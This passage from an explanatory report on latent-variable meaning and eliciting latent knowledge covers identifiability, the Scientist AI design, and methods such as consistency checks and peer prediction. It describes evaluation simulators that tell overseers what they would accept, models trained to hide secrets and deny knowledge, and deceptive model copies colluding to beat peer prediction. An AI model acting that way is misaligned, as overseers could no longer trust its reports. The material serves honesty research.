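In the example with three sources, the analyst knew that each source is right 80% of the time. Suppose the analyst has to learn this from the reports instead, and write r for the probability that a source is right. With a prior of 50%, the probability that k particular sources out of n assert a claim and the rest deny it is

½ · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k) + ½ · (1 − r)^k · r^(n − k).

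The two terms cover the cases where the claim is true and where it is false. Replacing r with 1 − r swaps them, so their sum stays the same. Sources that are right 80% of the time therefore produce every pattern of reports just as often as sources that are right 20% of the time.

| Reports | Probability if r is 80% | Probability if r is 20% | Claim is true if r is 80% | Claim is true if r is 20% |
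|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three assert | 0.26 | 0.26 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Two particular sources assert, the third denies | 0.08 | 0.08 | 80% | 20% |
| One particular source asserts, the others deny | 0.08 | 0.08 | 20% | 80% |
| All three deny | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

If r is 20%, people mostly assert things that are false. This is an implausible view of witnesses, but a million more reports of this kind would not be evidence against it. A system that learned this model could have the same ELBO as one that learned the ordinary model. It would also pass simulation-based calibration, because its simulated sources would be wrong 80% of the time too.

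This symmetry is generally called label swapping. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) calls a model generically identifiable up to label swapping if, for almost all parameter values, the observed distribution determines everything except which hidden state has which name. Three sources with independent errors are enough for this kind of identifiability, even if each source has its own error rates for true and false claims, because their reports supply seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Two sources are not enough, because they supply only three frequencies for five unknowns.

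A prior can settle which model to favor. If the analyst gives the ordinary model 99% and the swapped model 1%, those odds never change, because the reports are equally probable under both. Three assertions then make the claim 97.5% likely, and further assertions can't raise it above 99%. If the two models start out equally likely, the claim's probability stays at 50% however many sources assert it. A known base rate would also help. If 30% of such claims are true, the ordinary model, in which sources are right 80% of the time, predicts that they assert 38% of them, while the swapped model, in which sources are right 20% of the time, predicts 62%. But if the analyst has to learn the base rate too, the assertion rate can't distinguish the models, because a swapped model in which 70% of claims are true also predicts 38%.

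Suppose someone checks a claim that all three sources asserted and finds that it is true. This result is 64 times more probable under the ordinary model than under the alternative (0.512 against 0.008), and a second such result raises the factor to 4,096. Two checked claims can therefore give evidence for the ordinary model that a million unchecked claims cannot, as long as the sources are equally reliable about the claims nobody can check.

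### When the sources share an error

Now suppose the three sources all heard about the meeting from one colleague, and each repeats the colleague's version correctly 80% of the time. The reports then depend on the truth only through what the colleague said. The table shows what three assertions imply, depending on how often the colleague is right.

| How often the colleague is right | Probability of three assertions | Colleague's version supports the claim | The claim is true |
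|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 98.5% | 88.8% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 98.5% | 59.7% |
| 50% | 0.26 | 98.5% | 50% |

The reports look the same in every row. A network that learned from them could attach the words "the claim is true" to the colleague's version, because that variable fully explains the reports. In a larger dataset, the shared beliefs of a profession or a country could play the colleague's role.

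Verified facts help less with this confusion than with the swap. A colleague who is wrong 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of being right about all 20 claims that an analyst checks. People also tend to check the claims that are easy to check, which may be the ones the colleague gets right.

Evidence that doesn't pass through the colleague is more useful. Suppose a door log and a phone record each point to the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. When two independent indicators are right with probabilities a and b, the rate at which they agree satisfies

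2 · agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If the colleague is right 90% of the time, the colleague agrees with each record 74% of the time, and the two records agree with each other 68% of the time. From these agreement rates, (2a − 1)² for the colleague is 0.48 × 0.48/0.36, or 0.64, so the colleague is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The two solutions reflect the same swap as before, but the agreement rates now determine how strongly the colleague's answers are linked to the truth. The door log alone would not be enough to determine this, because 74% agreement also fits a colleague who is always right and a log that is right 74% of the time.

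### What makes a hidden variable recoverable

Researchers in representation learning have studied the same difficulty in disentanglement, the task of recovering the separate hidden factors behind images and other data. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific modelling, summarises a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that this is generally impossible without supervision or extra assumptions.

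The river model shows why. Its height was 2 × rainfall + 2 × snowmelt + noise, where rainfall and snowmelt were independent and normally distributed. If we define u as (rainfall + snowmelt)/√2 and v as (rainfall − snowmelt)/√2, then u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the height is √8 × u + noise. This is the "rainfall only" model from before, so the data can't rule out that its one active cause, labeled "rainfall", is an equal blend of rainfall and snowmelt.

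Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that an observed extra variable can restore identifiability if it changes the distribution of the hidden factors in a suitable way. In the river example, the month could be that variable. If snowmelt varies more in spring and rainfall does not, u and v become correlated in spring, so a model that requires independent causes within each month can rule out the blend. Separating the two causes also takes more measurements than a single river gauge provides. Even then, some ambiguity may remain, such as which factor is which and on what scale each is measured, as *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) explains for such results generally.

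Several recent results use other kinds of information:

- **Interventions.** An experimenter changes one hidden variable at a time and cuts it off from its usual causes. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for the general nonlinear case needed such interventions in pairs, and a known number of hidden variables. It gets by with weaker interventions but guarantees recovery only in blocks. If the truth of a claim and people's belief in it fell into the same block, the guarantee would not separate them.
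- **All combinations.** *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) needs neither labels nor interventions. It assumes a kind of orthogonality between the factors' effects, and that every combination of factors is possible. For truth and belief, the data would have to include falsehoods that people believe and truths that they reject.
- **Known groups of evidence.** Morioka and Hyvärinen, whose 2024 result *Position* also describes, assume that the observed variables fall into groups that each depend on a particular hidden factor. The door log helped in the earlier example because the analyst knew that it did not depend on the colleague.

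Most of this work is about continuous factors behind images or measurements, so it doesn't carry over directly to yes/no sentences. It still shows what kind of help to look for. Experimenters can't change what two people agreed at a past meeting, but they can stage meetings whose outcome they know.

Some questions have definite answers even when the meaning of the labels is undetermined. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) mentions work by Syrota and colleagues on relations that can be identified even when the hidden coordinates cannot. If three sources assert one claim and three assert another, both the ordinary model and the swapped one give a 97% probability that the claims have the same truth value. A guardrail could use such a relation to check whether a proposed action resembles one already known to be harmful.

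### Honest answers and answers that an evaluator would accept

A problem closely related to what a variable means arises when the system knows the answer but the developers reward it for something slightly different. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this case as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites their contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence.

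Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, a system's decisions and the reward. In their main example, a system reads a weather report and answers questions. Sunshine influences the temperature, rainfall and wind in the report, but the developers never observe the sunshine itself, so no arrow can run from it to the reward.

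Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when the linesman is wrong. A referee who wrongly suspects reliable linesmen of taking bribes may also make false calls honestly. They prove that, in suitable environments, the difference disappears for a sufficiently capable system whose observations always determine the right answer. Three fallible sources don't meet this condition, since they leave a 1.5% chance of error even when they agree.

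This standard of honesty is easier to meet than the Scientist AI's, because a system can answer "true" whether it thinks a claim is 51% or 99% likely. Honesty here also depends on the system's own model, while Bengio and colleagues measure it against the posterior from a fixed prior and dataset. Friedl and colleagues add that a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest while someone is scoring the forecasts, whereas developers want a system to stay honest after training, when its answers no longer earn a reward.

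### The two theorems

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system earns a point for each answer that matches the label. The system could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would conclude. Friedl and colleagues, who give a version of this example without the numbers, call a system that does the second an evaluation simulator.

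If the engineer regularly overlooks one kind of bug and mislabels 20 pieces of code for that reason, an honest system that spots the bug scores 980 and the simulator scores 1,000. Theorem 5.1 shows more generally that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. The mistakes have to be predictable, because if the engineer mislabelled 20 pieces at random, the system could not tell which ones, and the correct answer would still be its best guess about the label.

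If the engineer makes no mistakes, both systems score 1,000. They differ only after training, when someone submits code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Theorem 5.2 shows that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator.

The theorems rest on different assumptions. Theorem 5.1 uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that a system that performs optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. The theorem applies to almost all settings with one decision and one reward, as long as the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer doesn't affect anything else that influences the reward. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these conditions, but it does need the indifference. Throughout, Friedl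 and colleagues assume that developers and system share the same set of variables and that each question clearly picks out one of them. Swapped labels and shared errors can break that assumption, so they are problems in addition to the one in the theorems.

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Its proof is short. The two goals reward the same behaviour in training, so a method that could return any capable system could return one with the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either the honest system or the one with the wrong goal. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a developer who has a good reason to expect the honest system, but it does show that this reason must come from something other than the system's score.

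Two training methods make it harder for a system to succeed by imitating a poorly informed reviewer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) observes that if a reviewer who sees only a model's outputs could have produced the training data, simulating that reviewer is the easiest strategy to learn. Its data therefore come from a model that also sees the hidden instructions behind each response. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model on a range of evaluator qualities, so that developers can later request the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. With either method, the system could still imitate the better-informed reviewer, and developers could distinguish this from reporting the truth only where that reviewer is also wrong.

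Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. An evaluation simulator doesn't need a wish to deceive, so removing goals doesn't remove it. But the theorems assume a reward that matches an evaluator's judgements, and in the Scientist AI design no evaluator grades answers about latent variables. The nearest equivalent is the step that marks some records as verified. If every marked record is true, "this is true" and "this process would mark it as verified" fit the marked records equally well, and they differ only where the process would make a mistake. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both this paper and the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, so the two are better read as parts of one research effort than as opposing sides.

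### How the Scientist AI design fixes meanings

Requirement 4.6 is that a claim's truth must be among the possible causes of its assertion, but this only ensures that a hidden variable with the right name exists. Bengio and colleagues want to give that variable the right meaning through its connections to everything else, an approach they call semantic anchoring.

The same words describe both the hidden fact and the content of what somebody said, so the system can compress its data best by learning one representation for both. That representation has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, implications and contradictions across many authors and fields. A variable that secretly meant something different would need a longer description, and its predictions would have to be better to make up for the extra length.

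A further assumption, factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10), is that facts will have a central role in the most probable causal models. Besides the argument that one fact can explain many statements, Bengio and colleagues point out that people's beliefs usually have facts among their causes. Facts also constrain one another in a way that claims don't, since two people can make claims that contradict each other.

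Anchoring works well against the swap. Suppose that the two people at the meeting agreed on a price but not on a date, and a source reports on the sentence "they agreed on a price and a date". An ordinary source, who is right 80% of the time, usually denies it. In the swapped model, "they agreed on a price" is labeled false and "they agreed on a date" is labeled true, so the combined sentence is still false. But sources in that model usually assert false sentences, so it predicts that the source will assert this one. Enough reports on combined sentences would refute the swapped model without any verified facts. The model could fit those reports only if "and" also meant "or", which would be hard to sustain in a system that uses "and" in mathematics and computer code as well.

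Consistency checks work less well against shared errors. If the colleague's beliefs are consistent, they will pass every logical check even when they are false. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the two people agreed on a price and a date also believes that they agreed on a price. Paraphrasing or translating the sentence won't reveal the error either.

Bengio et al. ask for semantic coverage, which offers some protection here. It means that the system should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence. Suppose the colleague is right 60% of the time and the system is evenly split on whether "true" refers to the facts or to the colleague's version. After three assertions it would answer 79%, midway between the 59.7% and 98.5% that the two readings give separately. This is better than a confident misreading, but it requires the system to still treat the intended reading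 as possible.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio described the remaining risk as lopsided. In the worst case, he said, the system would withhold some things it could deduce, but its confident answers could be trusted, at least in the limit of unlimited data and computation. That would be enough for a cautious guardrail, which can block any action the system is unsure about. The argument assumes the system has learned the right concept from its true examples. If the variable tracked the colleague's version instead, the system's confident answers would be wrong whenever the colleague was.

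Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause the kind of harm the theorem covers. Misreading a word is a different kind of error, because it could affect every answer in which the word appears without any coordination.

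### Does compression favour truth over consensus?

The case for semantic anchoring depends on truth explaining the data more simply than people's beliefs do. The colleague example allows a rough test of this.

The colleague's version predicts the sources' reports as well as anything can. If a theory has to explain only those reports, including the facts behind that version makes the theory longer without improving its predictions. Adding the door log doesn't change this, because a theory could link the log to the colleague's version and predict that they agree 74% of the time.

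Including the truth in the theory starts to improve its predictions when both the door log and the phone record are available. A theory without the truth, which links each record separately to the colleague's version, predicts that the records agree with each other about 62% of the time, but they really agree 68% of the time. That theory therefore needs about 0.02 more bits per claim to describe the records. If including the truth makes the theory 100 bits longer, it becomes the better explanation after about 5,100 claims.

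So compression can favour truth over consensus only if the data contain several kinds of evidence whose errors are independent of what people believe. Groups of people who make different mistakes can provide such evidence, which is why Bengio and colleagues stress the variety of sources. There may be no such evidence about someone's private intentions, and the shorter theory may then leave out the truth.

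Research on language models gives some reason for concern, although these models train on a different objective. Researchers have found a simple notion of truth inside them, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points to language models that repeat common human misconceptions, and regards this as consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. It describes its own experimental condition with coherent falsehoods as a controlled version of the same observation. Mistakes that follow a coherent rule are as easy to compress as facts, while unrelated mistakes have to be stored one by one. The Scientist AI has an advantage here because it would separate claims from verified records, which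 ordinary language models do not do. The size of the advantage depends on how many verified records bear on the question.

Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a preference for short theories could stop a training method from treating an honest system and a simulator as equally good. The open question is whether the intended meaning is the shorter one for the question at hand.

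More data will not always settle what a hidden variable means, because two causal models that make the same predictions about every observable keep their prior odds however much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds or the other way round. The ambiguity is not harmless when the models differ on what an agent intends. A prior that favors shorter descriptions then gives a permanent advantage to the meaning with the shorter description, whether or not it is the intended one.

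### Tests of meaning

Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to test their assumptions about meaning:

- Minimal pairs compare two questions that differ only in form, such as "the claim is true" and "a source asserted the claim".
- Paraphrase and translation tests check that the answer stays the same when the wording changes.
- Contradiction and entailment tests check that the answers to related sentences fit together.
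- Tests across fields use factual sentences about subjects that the training data covered mostly through people's statements.

In the running example, after three independent sources assert the claim, it is 98.5% likely to be true, but a fourth source has only a 79% chance of asserting it. A system that answers 79% to both questions in this minimal pair has confused truth with what people say. The table compares several things that a system might have learned to call "true".

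| What the system calls "true" | Same answer for paraphrases | Claim and its negation add up to 100% | Follows the rules for "and" | Separates truth from the next assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the next source would say | Not always | Not always | Not always | No |
| The majority verdict on each sentence | Usually | Usually | Not always | Yes |
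| What a consistent group believes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swapped system fails on "and" because it can rate two claims together as more likely than either one alone. If two independent claims are each 90% likely, it gives each of them 10% but gives their combination 19%. Majority verdicts can fail because the sources that support one claim may not be the same ones that support the other. Suppose one source says that two people agreed on a price and a date, another says only a price, and a third says only a date. Most sources then support the price and most support the date, but only one in three supports both.

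None of these tests detects a system that has learned what a consistent group believes instead of what is true. A sharper minimal pair would compare "the claim is true" with "well-informed people believe the claim", but matching answers could mean either that the system has confused the two or that well-informed people are right. In the colleague example, answering 98.5% for both is a mistake if the colleague is right 90% of the time, but correct if the colleague is always right. We therefore can't set a pass mark for the test without knowing how often the colleague is wrong.

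In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described even a rough first version of Scientist AI as something still to be built, so there are no results from a working system yet. The closest evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property such as truth from a language model's internal activity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. A developer who tested such a probe only on affirmative statements would have wrongly concluded that it detected truth. The paper also reports that when the model knows fewer of the facts, a single direction in its activity captures less of what a full probe can read. This suggests that results on familiar facts may be a poor guide to results on the unfamiliar ones users would ask about.

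Asked at the 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of latent variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the system's meanings with those of an ordinary language model. These tests would expose a variable whose meaning had drifted into nonsense or whose labels had been swapped. They would be poor at detecting a variable that confuses truth with consensus, because the ordinary model may confuse them too. To detect that, developers need cases where the group that shares the consensus is wrong and someone else knows the answer.

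## Grading answers about hidden facts on real data

In a simulation, developers can generate as many cases with known answers as they like. With real data, they have to wait for a hidden fact to become known, verify some facts and withhold the results from the system, or plant a fact themselves. Without known answers, they can still compare a system's answers with one another or compare the reports of several systems.

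### Waiting for the fact to come out

In the early 1840s, Neptune was a latent variable. Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit, and astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Friedl and colleagues recount that Johann Gottfried Galle found the planet through a telescope in September 1846, one degree from its calculated position. The planets all stay close to a single line across the sky, so a random guess along that line would come within one degree of Neptune about once in 180 tries.

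The same kind of inference later failed. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the Neptune calculations, attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit without it. Grading the method on Neptune alone would have made it seem more reliable than it was.

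Developers can grade a system on real data by recording its probabilities and scoring them with a proper scoring rule once the facts emerge, for example when an archive opens. A bad average score over many facts shows that the probabilities were poor, but not why. Even an exact posterior would have scored badly on whether the planet Vulcan existed if its hypotheses left out relativity. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover errors of this kind, so developers would need to check the system's answers against the world to find them.

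The system must not have seen the answer already. A language model trained on modern text can't be tested on Neptune, because it has read about the discovery. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various next-day stock returns. They avoided this problem for their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, by using dates between August and December 2025, after its release. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Several of the other models had been trained on later data, so Andrews and Sarkar warn that memory may have influenced those scores.

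Stock returns are known after a day, but many hidden facts take decades to come out or never do. A guardrail has to allow or block an action before anyone knows what the agent intended.

### Holding back verified answers

Developers can grade answers sooner by verifying some facts themselves. They give the system the conflicting reports, withhold the verified facts, and then compare the system's answers with those facts.

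This is standard practice in truth discovery, the task of working out what is true from sources that disagree. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a classic method for combining several doctors' judgements about the same patients. It starts with a guess at each true answer, often the majority view. It then estimates each source's error rates as if the guesses were correct, uses these rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This is the EM algorithm, with the truth as the hidden variable.

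The method can overrule a majority of sources. Suppose it has learned that one source is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first asserts a claim and the others deny it, the odds that the claim is true, starting from a probability of 50%, are 19 × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

The Latent Truth Model, which Bo Zhao and colleagues published in 2012, gives each source two error rates, one for leaving out true facts and one for asserting false ones. An online bookshop that lists only the first author of each book leaves out many true facts but asserts few false ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the model on data about book authors and film directors, using a small sample of each that people had checked by hand.

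Small samples limit what such a grade can show. If a method gets 95 of 100 checked items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Even a method that gets all 100 right could still have an error rate of 3%, which is too high for a guardrail that has to detect risks of 1%.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the answers of a single language model. The researchers had a pretrained model label the examples in a dataset as true or false without any outside labels. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also applies simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The researchers then trained the model on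 the resulting labels and graded it on answers they had held back.

On mathematics problems and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with no labels, and one of them independently replicated it with different code. In another test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on correct labels, while human annotators were right about 60% of the time.

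The labels for the blog posts came from what the bloggers had said about themselves, which are communication acts in the terms of the Scientist AI design. The test would have penalised a system that correctly doubted one of these statements, because held-back answers can show that a system is wrong only to the extent that the answers are right.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected the method to fail. They prompted the model to judge which of two poems was better, but the held-back labels always favoured the poem that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why such methods work, treating the pretrained model as a prior under which the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description.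 On this account, the method recovers truth when truth is the pattern that pretraining has made easiest to describe, so it depends on the same assumption as the Scientist AI's argument from compression.

### Planting a fact

A wrong answer can come from a bad inference or from a system that doesn't report what it has inferred. To study the second problem separately, researchers can train a model to use a fact but deny having it. Because the researchers know the fact, they can measure how often someone else recovers it.

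*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models that conceal information in three settings. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. A third adapted its advice to the user's gender but claimed not to know it. The researchers first confirmed that each model used its secret. For instance, the gender model correctly answered questions that depended on the user's gender.

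A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some of the auditor's techniques needed only the secret-keeping model's text, while others read that model's internal activity. When the researchers asked the secret-keeping model about its secrets directly, the best text-based techniques let the auditor guess the instruction and the gender correctly more than 90% of the time. A random guess about gender would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although combining several techniques later improved the results. Reading internal activity helped less overall, perhaps because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret.

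If an elicitation technique can't recover a fact that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no other hidden facts. Success is weaker evidence about how well the technique finds facts nobody planted, since planted ones may be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, two of the models were trained only on data about their secrets. This left such strong traces in the models' internal activity that techniques for reading it looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They caution that secrets from longer and more complex training may be spread more widely through a network and be harder to extract.

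These experiments test whether a model's report matches information the model has already learned. They can't show that the information is correct. Success on planted secrets also doesn't guarantee that a technique will make the next system honest, and neither does correct feedback in training. Developers could also plant a shared mistake. For example, they could write fictional documents in which every expert repeats a colleague's wrong account of a meeting, while a door log and a phone record contradict it. A system would pass if it relied on the records instead of following the experts' consensus. However, the developers would have made the answer discoverable, and it may not be discoverable from real evidence.

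### Checking that the answers fit together

Some errors are visible without an answer key. If a system assigns 90% probability to a claim and 20% to its negation, at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

Bets can measure how large the mistake is. If the two probabilities are the prices of bets that pay $1, someone who sells the system both bets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether the claim is true or false. Bets that guarantee a profit in this way are called a Dutch book. The total stake is $2, so the 10-cent profit is 5 cents per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar use the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked as their measure of incoherence. They point out that it equals the smallest amount by which every answer must be allowed to change for the answers to become coherent. Here, lowering both by five percentage points gives 85% and 15%.

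The exact posterior is always coherent, so at least one of the two answers must be five or more percentage points from it, even though nobody has calculated it. Few other tests on real data show as much about how far an answer is from the posterior.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each model 14 logically related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models. So on average, any coherent forecast would differ from at least one of Mistral's 14 answers by about 20 percentage points or more. Irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold, and adding a real news headline about the company also increased it.

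The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't imply accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier generation of models against ten logical rules. One rule is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both. Violations of some rules, including this kind of rule about conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with Brier scores on real events. Violations of other rules were poor indicators of accuracy.

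They then built a forecaster that also answered related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. Its answers became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not under other rules. Coherence had been a useful sign of a good forecaster before anyone optimised for it, but enforcing it did not make the forecasts more accurate. This is another reason why removing inconsistencies would not be enough to train a Scientist AI.

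Current models still break simple rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%. The totals were off by an average of 6 percentage points for a model called Jev and 29 points for Qwen3.8-27B, using the probability of Qwen's first output token. On average, Qwen's token probabilities gave a total 26 points too low, while the probabilities it wrote out gave a total about 5 points too high. A developer would have to decide which set of probabilities counts as the model's answer before grading it.

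The result also depends on which rule is tested. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone when tested in English. On a second test, where probabilities should only rise or only fall as a quantity in the question increases, all five models got the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of cases.

A strict pass mark can make the failures look worse than they are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) read probabilities from the internal activity of several models and found that at most 0.206% of cases met four coherence conditions to within one part in 100 million. At that tolerance, even a negligible error counted as a failure. For a guardrail, the size of a violation matters more than whether the conditions hold exactly.

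### When coherence becomes the training target

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed using coherence to find out what a language model knows. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on a model's internal activity. For each question, the probe gives a probability p₁ to the version that ends in "yes" and p₀ to the version that ends in "no". Training minimises

[p₁ − (1 − p₀)]² + min(p₁, p₀)².

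The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 50% for everything. Burns and colleagues expected that few things in a network besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero training loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question has more than ten words, outputting p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0 for long questions and the reverse for short ones. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

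The theorem shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with experiments. They took film reviews that a model could classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%). In a substantial number of training runs, the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

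In a more realistic version, the text described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Alice plays much the same role as the colleague whose version of the meeting all three sources repeat. Two simpler methods that pick out the most prominent pattern in the network's activity also predicted Alice's opinion, which suggests that prominence mattered more than coherence.

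These were small models by current standards, but the theorem depends on the objective rather than the model. The objective checks only a claim and its negation. Adding rules for "and" and "or" would rule out the question-length feature, because a combined question can be long when both of its parts are short, but it would not rule out Alice's beliefs if they are consistent.

### Scoring reports against other reports

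Economists and statisticians have developed ways to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, a source scores well if its report helps predict another source's report.

Suppose two sources are each right about a claim 80% of the time. Before hearing from either, an observer gives the second source a 50% chance of asserting the claim. If the first source asserts it, the observer raises that chance to 68%. The first source's score is the logarithm of the new probability of the second source's answer divided by the old one. That is ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the second source asserts the claim and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. A source who believes the claim expects the other to assert it 68% of the time, so its expected score is 0.07 for an honest report and −0.21 for a lie.

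This calculation assumes that the other source is honest and that everyone agrees on the 80% and the 50%. The first assumption can't be dropped. If every source tosses a coin, no report helps to predict another, everyone scores zero, and no source can raise its score by being honest. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Sources expect a higher score here if all are honest than if all toss coins, so they have a reason to prefer honesty. Systematic lying, which again swaps the true and false labels, is harder to exclude. If every source says the opposite of what it believes and the observer knows this, the reports predict one another just as well as honest ones, and the expected score is still 0.07.

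Shared mistakes cause more trouble for peer prediction. If the sources are repeating their colleague's version of the meeting, their scores are the same whether the colleague is always right or right half the time. Suppose one source has seen a signed document that proves the colleague wrong, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the next source will repeat the colleague's version. Peer prediction would give this source an expected score of −0.30 for telling the truth and 0.16 for repeating the mistake, even though no other source knows the answer.

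Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can sometimes avoid this by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of sources have seen the document and deny the claim, and the other 70% repeat the colleague's version. The first group knows about the mistake and predicts that 30% will deny the claim. The second group doesn't know about the document and predicts 10%. The method uses the geometric mean of these predictions, which is about 14%. Denial is more common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.30/0.139), or 0.77. Assertion scores −0.18.

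Truth serum also assumes a large group of people who share a prior, and it has the same uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone answers by tossing a coin. It can find a truth that most people have missed only if some people know it, so the second question doesn't help if nobody has seen the document.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their dataset had about 37,000 questions with known answers, but they used these answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model with eight billion parameters on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a model with only 135 million parameters as the observer, and it recovered most of the loss. Rewarding the model according to the observer's direct judgement of each answer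 worked less well, even when the observer had seven billion parameters.

The theory behind the method covers one source deceiving alone, not several deceiving together. In a test with four copies of a model and a seven-billion-parameter observer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive. Results were better with a smaller observer, but not reliable when three of the four copies were deceptive.

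The choice of observer can reverse the grades in other ways. In a separate test, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the observer had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had seven billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several observers on a small set of questions with known answers and using the best. This is sensible, but the method is meant for questions without known answers, and it would then depend on having some. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

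### The facts that get checked

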